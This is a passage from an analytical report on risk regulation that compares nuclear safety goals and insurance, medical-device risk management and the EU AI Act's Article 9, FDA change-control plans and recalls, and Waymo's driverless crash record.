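Neither guideline is a legal limit. If a plant exceeds one, the NRC expects that any change its owner proposes will not increase the risk. The agency's outside advisers warned in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", and the NRC still requires backup safeguards whatever the calculation shows.

The goals count only deaths, which leaves a large gap. Nobody at Fukushima died of acute radiation sickness, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and some towns stayed empty for years. A US plant could meet both health objectives and still carry a substantial risk of an accident like that. NRC staff raised the issue in 1997 and again in 2000, noting that there was no goal for land contamination, and after Fukushima they offered the commissioners a way to explore one. In 2013 the commissioners chose only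 to update their guidance on weighing costs and benefits.

### What the accident record shows

Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten accidents with core damage up to the end of 2021, treating the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one. The industry now has around 20,000 reactor-years of experience, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. The resulting rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years is five times the NRC's guideline and ten times the estimate in WASH-1400. If the true rate had been the guideline's 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year throughout, the expected number of accidents would have been two, and the chance of ten or more would have been about 1 in 20,000.

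So the world's reactors as a group have not met the guideline, though today's reactors may. Visualizing Energy argues that the current risk is well below the historical average, and several of the ten accidents happened in small early designs that nobody would build now. The world's reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years when one at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986. In the roughly 16,000 reactor-years since then, Fukushima has been the only core-damage accident at a power station, a rate of about 0.6 per 10,000 reactor-years.

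That is within the guideline, but two choices make the rate look lower. The count starts just after one disaster and so excludes it, and it treats Fukushima as one event, although the guideline applies to each reactor and three melted there. Counted by reactor, the rate is 1.9 per 10,000 reactor-years. Even if Fukushima counts once, a single event in 16,000 reactor-years gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 per 10,000. The modern record is therefore compatible with both the guideline rate of 10⁻⁴ and a rate three times as high, and will remain so for decades. The 417 reactors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2026) listed in July would have a core-damage accident about every 24 years at the guideline rate and every 8 years at the upper bound.

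### Who pays after an accident

In 1957 the United States had no record of reactor accidents from which to price insurance. Insurers pooled $60 million, the most they were willing to risk. In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress added a government guarantee of $500 million and limited the plant owner's liability to the combined $560 million. Underwriters set the first premiums by judgement. They held much of the money in reserve and refunded it after ten years if the industry's claims had stayed low, which returned part of any overpayment. If the premiums were too low, the limit on cover capped the insurers' losses.

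Congress later replaced the government's guarantee with a promise by the reactor owners to pay for one another's accidents. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, with a possible surcharge of 5%:

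site insurance: $0.5 billion

95 × $158 million ≈ $15.0 billion

95 × $7.9 million ≈ $0.75 billion

The total is about $16.3 billion. The owners pay into the shared fund only after an accident at any site has used up that site's own insurance. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these payments "retrospective premiums". The owners are not liable for damages above the total, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

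No accident has yet drawn on the shared fund. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, although the accident exposed the public to very little radiation. They paid roughly $151 million for all claims between 1957 and 2000, including those from Three Mile Island.

A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. Before expenses and investment income, insurers would break even if the site used up its cover about once every 450 years. If large early releases at the guideline rate of 10⁻⁵ a year were the only source of claims, the break-even premium would be only $5,000 a year. Part of the difference pays for smaller accidents, lawyers and the capital insurers must hold, as the bill for Three Mile Island suggests. Some of it probably reflects insurers' doubt that the rate is as low as 10⁻⁵.

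According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), critics call the cap on liability an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets. Supporters reply that the system guarantees compensation that ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all. The response to Three Mile Island supports the claim about speed, because insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses during the emergency. But losses could exceed the fund, and quick payment doesn't determine who would bear the excess. In 2016 Japan's government put compensation for Fukushima at ¥7.9 trillion, then about $70 billion, more than four times the American total. US homeowners could not claim the excess from their own insurers, because ordinary property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

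The size of the subsidy depends on the same uncertain probabilities as the safety goals. Suppose an accident could do $100 billion of damage beyond what the fund covers. At one such accident per million reactor-years, the public bears an expected loss of $100,000 a year for each reactor. At one per 10,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year, several times what the site pays for insurance. Nobody can tell from the accident record which rate is closer to the truth.

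A better defence of the scheme is that most electricity companies could not pay $70 billion. Without a cap, the owner of the damaged plant would be liable for everything and would go bankrupt, and victims might recover less than the shared fund now guarantees. The cap therefore costs victims less than it seems to, at least compared with suing a single company. This defence does not justify keeping the fund at $16 billion if the owners together could afford more.

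### Inspection by other owners

The retrospective premium is the same for well-run and badly run reactors, so it gives an owner little extra reason to take care at its own plant, though it does give every owner a reason to worry about the others. Owners had also learned from Three Mile Island that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. In December 1979, after criticism from a presidential commission, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

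About every two years, a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and other companies' plants spends around two weeks at a site. The inspectors watch people at work, interview them and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The ratings are not public, but the companies' chief executives hear at a private meeting how every plant has done.

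Ratings also affect insurance costs. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, separate from the liability insurance that compensates the public. The only provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the plant owners. It considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poorly rated plant pays more. The owners would all share the cost of an accident at a bad plant, so they have little reason to undercharge it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a specialised insurer of this kind for the largest AI developers.

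Peer inspection failed seriously at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the site of one of the two reactors studied in WASH-1400. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but it had no power to close the plant, and little changed. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left. The secrecy of INPO's inspections may have made staff franker with the inspectors, but it also kept the public from learning what they had found.

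INPO had the advantage that most American electricity companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so a manager who showed a visiting engineer how the plant worked was not helping a competitor.

### Admitting AI to nuclear plants

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026) has completed a seven-month trial with industry on AI for computer vision and data classification. It also commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to consider how AI could be used in operations that affect nuclear material. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software.

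Engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the correct output for every input, so they also lack a full definition of failure. Testing covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a model that handles two similar images correctly may still fail on an image between them. A fault tree needs a list of the ways a part can fail and a probability for each, and neither is available for an AI component. Adelard also warns against using a model's own confidence scores in reliability calculations.

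Updates make this worse, because even reordering the training data can alter the finished model. Almost any change therefore means validating the model again from the beginning, and in most applications a person would have to prepare or review each test case. Adelard considers systems that keep learning in service mostly impossible to justify.

It does not recommend a ban. Under Britain's ALARP rule, an operator could justify a system containing AI in three ways:

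- **Any output is safe.** An AI system might adjust a control setting within a range where every value is harmless. Adelard observes that a random number generator would pass this test too, so the operator must also show that the AI does the job better than something simpler.
- **Something else catches the errors.** A conventional program might block dangerous commands, or a person might check them. People tend to stop checking a system that is usually right, and Adelard notes that they can end up as a "liability sink", blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of spotting. A monitor trained on the same data as the AI may have the same blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure.
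- **The AI removes a greater risk than it adds.** A robot could enter a contaminated building in place of a worker.

Adelard advises developing assurance methods for systems that inform, advise or exercise limited control before attempting full autonomy. The argument that an AI system removes a greater risk than it adds seems the most attractive, but it is the hardest to complete because the operator has no reliable figure for one of the two risks. It works best where the conclusion would hold even if the AI failed often. If a robot replaces a worker in a radioactive area and its worst error is getting stuck in an empty room, its failure rate hardly matters, because the worker still avoids the radiation. For an AI system that controls a reactor's cooling, the argument would depend on the failure rate.

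## Medical devices that use machine learning

A medical device can injure some patients and still be worth using because it helps many more. Regulators therefore weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit, a comparison that is not part of the aviation limits or the nuclear safety goals. This comparison is central to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which applies to software that reads scans as well as to pacemakers and artificial hips.

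### From hazard to residual risk

ISO 14971 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation as one that exposes people to a hazard, and harm as the injury or damage that may follow. The manufacturer estimates the probability of harm using the loss identity, but replaces the failure with the hazardous situation.

The manufacturer first writes down the device's intended use and the level of risk it considers acceptable, since the standard sets no limits. It then lists the hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimates each risk. To reduce a risk, it should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. It must check that each control is in place and works, and look for new risks that the control creates. If a risk still exceeds the limit and no further control is practicable,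 the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's benefit. It also judges all the remaining risks together, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

Some software looks for a blocked artery on the brain scans of patients with a suspected stroke. Surgeons can often remove the clot, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. The software alerts a specialist when it finds a likely blockage, and a radiologist still reads every scan. In an invented example, a group of hospitals makes 10,000 such scans a year, and 1,000 of them show a blockage. The software finds 90% of the blockages and wrongly flags 10% of the other scans. That means 100 missed blockages, 900 correct alerts and 900 false alarms, so half of all alerts are false.

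For a missed case, the hazard is the absent alert. The hazardous situation arises when staff assume from the lack of an alert that the scan isn't urgent and leave it in the queue. The harm is the brain damage caused by the extra delay. Suppose this would seriously harm 10 of the 100 patients, and the manufacturer cuts that number to 4 by adding a timer that warns staff about any scan still unread after 15 minutes. False alarms harm other people, because a sicker patient may have to wait while a specialist studies a scan with no blockage. If one false alarm in 300 causes serious harm, 3 more patients are seriously harmed. Suppose also that faster treatment spares one in 25 of the correctly flagged patients from serious disability, which is 36 people.

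The manufacturer could also make the software more sensitive, so that it finds 95% of blockages but wrongly flags 20% of the other scans.

| Per 10,000 scans | Original setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Blockages found | 900 | 950 |
| Blockages missed | 100 | 50 |
| False alarms | 900 | 1,800 |
| Patients harmed after a missed case | 4 | 2 |
| Patients harmed by false alarms | 3 | 6 |
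| Patients helped | 36 | 38 |

The change halves the harm from missed cases, but the total number of patients harmed rises from 7 to 8. The number helped also rises, from 36 to 38. The number helped minus the number harmed therefore increases from 29 to 30, while the ratio of helped to harmed falls from about 5.1 to 4.8. Which setting is better depends on which measure is used, and ISO 14971 has no formula for choosing between the measures.

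The balance of benefit and harm also depends on where doctors use the software. If only 2% of scans show a blockage, the original setting gives 180 correct alerts and 980 false ones. With the same accuracy, the software then helps about 7 patients and harms about 4.

### The dispute over "as far as possible"

A second detection program, built by a different team, might find some of the blockages the first one misses, but it might also double the price. Whether European law would require the second program depends on how one reads the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible".

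Earlier editions of ISO 14971 treated the legal duty to reduce risk much like ALARP, which lets a manufacturer take cost into account. The European Commission objected in 2010 (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*). The 2012 European edition then listed where the standard deviated from the law, including that the law required risk reduction without "any room for economic considerations" (quoted in BONEZONE's *How Far is “Possible” for Risk Management?*).

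According to LRQA, a certification company, this strict reading meant that a manufacturer could not use cost to justify leaving out a control, had to weigh risk against benefit in every case, and could not stop at an "acceptable level" of risk if another control would improve safety. The maker of the stroke software would have to add the second program unless that program's false alarms cancelled out the gain in safety.

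There is a good argument for a rule that excludes cost. Without one, the manufacturer could save money by leaving out a safeguard whose absence harms patients. The manufacturer also sets its own limit for acceptable risk and holds the cost figures, so an outsider can hardly test a claim that a control is too expensive. If cost is excluded, the manufacturer can't avoid adding a control by exaggerating its cost.

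Companies that had to apply the rule complained that it set no point at which they could stop reducing risk. European law leaves the certification of most riskier devices to "notified bodies", mostly private companies that governments authorise and manufacturers pay. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017) warned that a strict interpretation of the rule could restrict patients' access to safe and affordable devices. BONEZONE notes that the directives then in force mentioned economic considerations only in a preamble, and infers that lawmakers did not mean to exclude them. That inference is weak, because lawmakers who required everything possible without mentioning cost in the requirement itself could just as well have meant that cost does not count.

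The current Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, specifies that manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A company therefore doesn't have to weaken an electric surgical knife until it no longer cuts, an example that Fraser and Bello y Villarino take from ISO's guidance. The regulation's definition doesn't mention money, but cost matters indirectly under the same guidance, because a risk control can make a device so expensive that patients cannot get it. The European edition of the risk management standard no longer lists deviations from the international edition, and the technical content of the two is now identical, according to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*.

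### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The argument resumed in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its draft of Article 9, on risk management for "high-risk" AI systems, took the phrase "as far as possible" from device law but left out that law's definition of the phrase. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a literal reading is unworkable because a developer can always add another safeguard and so cannot know when it has done enough. "State of the art" does not set a principled limit either, because in practice it can mean little more than what the industry already does. They also argue that companies will weigh costs anyway and hide the calculation, citing advice to device makers to keep any economic analysis in a separate document.

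They prefer an open test of reasonableness, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of a precaution and any loss of usefulness. The point about concealment is persuasive, because an auditor can challenge an argument about cost only if it can see that argument. But openness would not make the manufacturer's figures easier to verify. ALARP partly addresses both concerns, because it allows the manufacturer to consider cost but requires it to prove that the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

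Lawmakers dropped "as far as possible" without adopting an explicit test of reasonableness. Under the final text, which the European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be such that each "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9(5) then requires three kinds of measure:

- (a) eliminating or reducing the identified risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development";
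- (b) where appropriate, mitigation and controls for risks that the provider cannot eliminate;
- (c) information for the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, training.

Read literally, "technically feasible" is no less demanding than "possible", because many feasible safeguards are ruinously expensive. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless treats the provision as a form of ALARP. Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion, but other wording in it supports his reading. It covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and calls for "appropriate" measures. Other lawyers think an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits is enough, or doubt that a provider may count a system's benefits at all. Excluding benefits would weaken the case for the stroke software,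 which rests on the 36 patients it helps.

Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance. In effect, it requires a bound but lets the provider choose the figure.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year, and to AI in other regulated products from the same date. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they will apply from 2 December 2027.

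Medical device makers wanted an exemption like the one machinery got, which DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates will save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe objects that medical technology was not exempted, although the Commission had proposed in December to remove the overlap. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only the narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk rules. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicate requirement.

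A system on sale before the deadline is subject to the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that sells only to private hospitals could therefore avoid Article 9 by launching before the deadline and making no significant design changes, even if such changes would make the system safer.

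### Approving changes in advance

Test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppose the stroke software misses 100 blockages out of 1,000, and the manufacturer retrains it on images from newer scanners. The new version misses only 80 of the same 1,000, but the old version found 30 of those 80. Those 30 patients are worse off with the new version, and they may all have been scanned on the same older machine. The manufacturer has to test the new version to find this out.

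In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Requiring such a review for every retraining would discourage improvements. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer then doesn't need another submission to release changes that follow the plan.

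A plan for the stroke software might allow retraining on images from new scanners. The manufacturer would have to show, with 95% confidence, that each version finds at least 88% of blockages in scans the developers had never used. A version that found 900 out of 1,000 blockages would pass, but one that found 270 out of 300 would fail, because the smaller test leaves more uncertainty about the same 90% rate. If the manufacturer wanted the software to detect bleeding as well, it would have to submit that change to the FDA for review.

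Adelard warned that almost any change to a model used in a nuclear plant means validating it from the beginning, and that still applies here. The old evidence does not carry over to a changed model, but the plan sets in advance what new evidence will be enough, so the manufacturer cannot choose the passing mark after seeing the results. The manufacturer could still keep testing new versions until one passes. A version whose true performance is just below 88% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests ten such versions, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A sound plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the standard after each failure.

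The EU's AI Act similarly does not count changes to a system that continues to learn as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment. Neither arrangement covers changes outside the model. If a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, the unchanged software may perform worse.

### What recalls and incident reports show

The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by 10 July 2025, according to TechTarget. Nearly all reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to run a prospective study, which would follow patients from the start to see how the device performs.

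Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Of the 182 recalls, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. Seventy-nine (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share reported for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for medical specialty, type of manufacturer and year of clearance, Lee and colleagues calculated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

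The 43% figure could overstate how often recalls come early, because the number of AI devices has grown quickly and a device cleared last year can only have had an early recall. Another calculation in the same study accounts for the time each device had been on the market. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year. The rate fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and about 0.9% a year over the two after that. Recalls are therefore concentrated early, which suggests that the first year of use exposes faults that were not found in the review before sale.

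The link between recalls and missing validation is less certain. Manufacturers recalled 43 of 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to August 2024. Devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" Lee and colleagues' figures.

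Recalls are a poor measure of harm. A recall may mean only a software correction, and a careful manufacturer may issue more of them than a careless one. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be one reason. Another could be that large companies have more customers to notice faults. The recall database cannot be used to distinguish these explanations because it does not record how often each device was used. At least 27 of the recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards, which are unlikely to be algorithmic errors.

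Incident reports have worse gaps. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but someone must first connect the injury with the device. This is harder with a missed blockage than with a crashed program, because a missed blockage looks like an ordinary stroke with a bad outcome. In the invented example, missed cases seriously harm 4 patients a year. If staff trace half of those injuries to the missing alert and report a tenth of those, the manufacturer will hear of one case every five years. The reports that do arrive may not show whether the AI was involved. Of 429 reports about AI devices in one analysis of the FDA's database, 108 described problems that might have involved the AI, and 148 gave too little information to tell.

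To learn the real failure rate, a hospital would have to check a random sample of the scans that the software did not flag. The stroke software leaves 8,200 of the 10,000 scans unflagged, and 100 of those, or 1 in 82, contain a missed blockage. A sample of 2,000 unflagged scans would therefore include about 24 with a missed blockage.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone in place of the approved medical gel. At least 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and approved its quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave staff the chance to hide the evidence. It never inspected PIP's business records, which could have exposed the switch, and did not order tests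 of the implants. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

The narrow scope of the audit explains why TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud at PIP better than the fact that PIP chose and paid its own auditor. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. An auditor paid by the government that did only what the law required could have missed the fraud as well. Payment by the manufacturer does create a conflict of interest, because a notified body known for being difficult may lose customers, and the same conflict can arise in audits of AI developers. But nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland ignored the fraud to keep a client, and the company maintained that PIP had deceived it.

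The pricing of this risk also failed, because PIP collapsed in 2010 and could not compensate the women, and its insurance covered only those who had their operations in France. Many victims therefore sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court held it liable for negligence.

The Medical Device Regulation now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of certain products, but manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies. For software, the equivalent of testing a sample is confirming that the model running in hospitals is the one the manufacturer tested. An auditor can do this by comparing the files if it has access to both.

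## Robotaxis: what 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless taxis replace human drivers, whose crashes have been recorded for decades. Regulators can compare their crash rates per mile, which is simpler than weighing a medical device's benefits against its harms. Fatal crashes are harder to compare because they are rare. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States.

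In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no worse. The answer was 275 million miles without a single death. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, restate the calculation, which is the rule of three applied to miles:

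3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. RAND estimated that showing a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles of driving, during which around 43 people would die.

### What prior evidence is worth

RAND's figure uses only the road test. A company may have other reasons to trust its car, such as simulations or a simple backup system that engineers can check thoroughly. Bayesian statistics can combine these reasons with the test results, but the analyst must normally first assign a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody has grounds for that much detail, so some of it is invented, and when a test contains few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result.

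Zhao and colleagues use a method they call conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor also accepts that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many sets of probabilities fit these two beliefs, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car.

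If nobody has died, the least favourable set puts 90% on a car exactly a hundred times safer than human drivers and 10% on a car only just worse than them. (A much worse car would be easier to expose.) The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1. Over n miles without a death, the odds grow by a factor of e^(n × 1.08 × 10⁻⁸), where 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ is the difference between the two death rates:

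e^(n × 1.08 × 10⁻⁸) = 19/9, so n ≈ 69 million

An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, more than RAND's method requires.

A single death changes these figures drastically. The least favourable assumption is now that a safe car would be so safe, at 10⁻¹⁵, that a death would be almost impossible. On that assumption, the death is strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

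| Miles needed to show a death rate no worse than human drivers' | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| Road test alone | 275 million | 435 million |
| With 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| With 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

Much of the jump to 1.56 billion comes from the floor of 10⁻¹⁵. That floor is not credible for a car in traffic, because other drivers will sometimes crash into it and kill someone. If the assessor raises the floor to one hundredth of the human rate, the requirement falls to about 500 million miles. The 90% is a bigger concern, because the evidence for it comes mostly from the company, and an overconfident assessor will accept too short a test.

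### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the five areas where it drove these miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
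| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figure of 0.01 is based on very few crashes. Waymo calculates that it had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%. That implies Waymo had 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had 58.

Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, which gives a 95% interval for the rate behind them. The lower limit is the expected number of crashes at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the number at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For three crashes the limits are 0.62 and 8.77:

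0.62 ÷ 271.3 ≈ 0.002 per million miles

8.77 ÷ 271.3 ≈ 0.032 per million miles

Even the upper limit is less than a sixth of the benchmark. The reduction in serious-injury crashes is therefore between 85% and 99%, if the benchmark is right.

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash reports and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Location matters because the human rate of serious-injury crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

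Some remaining differences make Waymo look safer by comparison. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, while Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so there are no occupants to be injured. If the company cannot obtain the police report on a crash, it records the severity as unknown. Other differences make Waymo look less safe. People leave many crashes unreported, and the benchmark for serious injuries does not correct for this. The researchers also cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

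The whole advantage would disappear only if human drivers had fewer than 9 serious-injury crashes over this distance, not 58. These differences are unlikely to add up to an error that large. The advantage over a sober, attentive person in a new car is probably smaller, but nobody has the mileage data to calculate it. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it takes the crashes from reports that federal regulators require and publishes its data so others can repeat the work.

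### What can be said about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal, apart from any with a missing police report. At least one crash involving a Waymo car has been fatal. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles.

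Even with no fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles would give a 95% upper bound of 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09 deaths. One fatal crash raises the bound to 1.75, and three raise it to 2.86. The record therefore cannot show whether Waymo's cars kill more people than human drivers do, since about three people would die over the same distance at the national rate. That rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths, not crashes.

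Indirect evidence is more encouraging. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Together with the large fall in serious injuries, this makes it likely that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers on city streets. The inference would fail if the software had a rare fault that was usually fatal, such as one that appeared only at high speed.

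### School buses and closed lanes

Media reports prompted the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to open an investigation in October 2025 into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect was that a car would stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then set off again while they were still flashing.

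Waymo issued a recall in December, after it had already sent new software to the affected cars. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents (NTSB). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the fix was sufficient and rejected a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

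In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said that every car had the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This suggests that the fix did not eliminate the fault, though it may have reduced it. The later period may be longer, and a growing fleet meets more buses, so NHTSA needs the number of violations per stopped bus to judge whether the fix helped. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

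Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes also failed repeatedly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June, and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes those in the autumn.

| Waymo's response | What happened next |
|---|---|
| April 2026: restricts freeway driving after six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, until it has improved how cars respond to closures | 18 May: seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
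| June: recalls 3,871 vehicles and installs new software | 1 October to 6 November: eight more incidents |
| 6 November: updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes | 9 November: three cars enter lanes marked off with cones |

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

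On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 vehicles for each, apparently the whole fleet. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, one report put the number at 3,871, but that is the figure in the official filing for June. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal fault before it filed, but its only remedy so far for closed lanes was to keep its cars off freeways.

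According to Waymo, none of the eleven incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury. That is weak evidence that driving into a closed lane is harmless. Even if the incidents were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision would be 24% per incident. Three of them happened on the same day, so they were not fully independent.

### How a good average can hide a shared fault

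These failures do not affect Waymo's serious-injury rate of 0.01 per million miles. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, and the comparison leaves out freeways. The rate could stay low even if it included both, because an average shows little about how failures are distributed.

If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right. Seven Waymo cars made the same mistake on one day because they ran the same software, and according to the June filing, an estimated 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. This is a common-cause failure, like the loss of the generators at Fukushima to flooding. In May 2026 another recall covered 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for standing water and then drive into it, according to NHTSA.

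The average looks good as long as the conditions that trigger such a fault are rare or luck prevents serious harm. Suppose a faulty update made every car cause a serious-injury crash once in 100,000 miles. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would then cause 50 such crashes a week, almost as many as the 55 that Waymo calculates it has avoided in its whole history.

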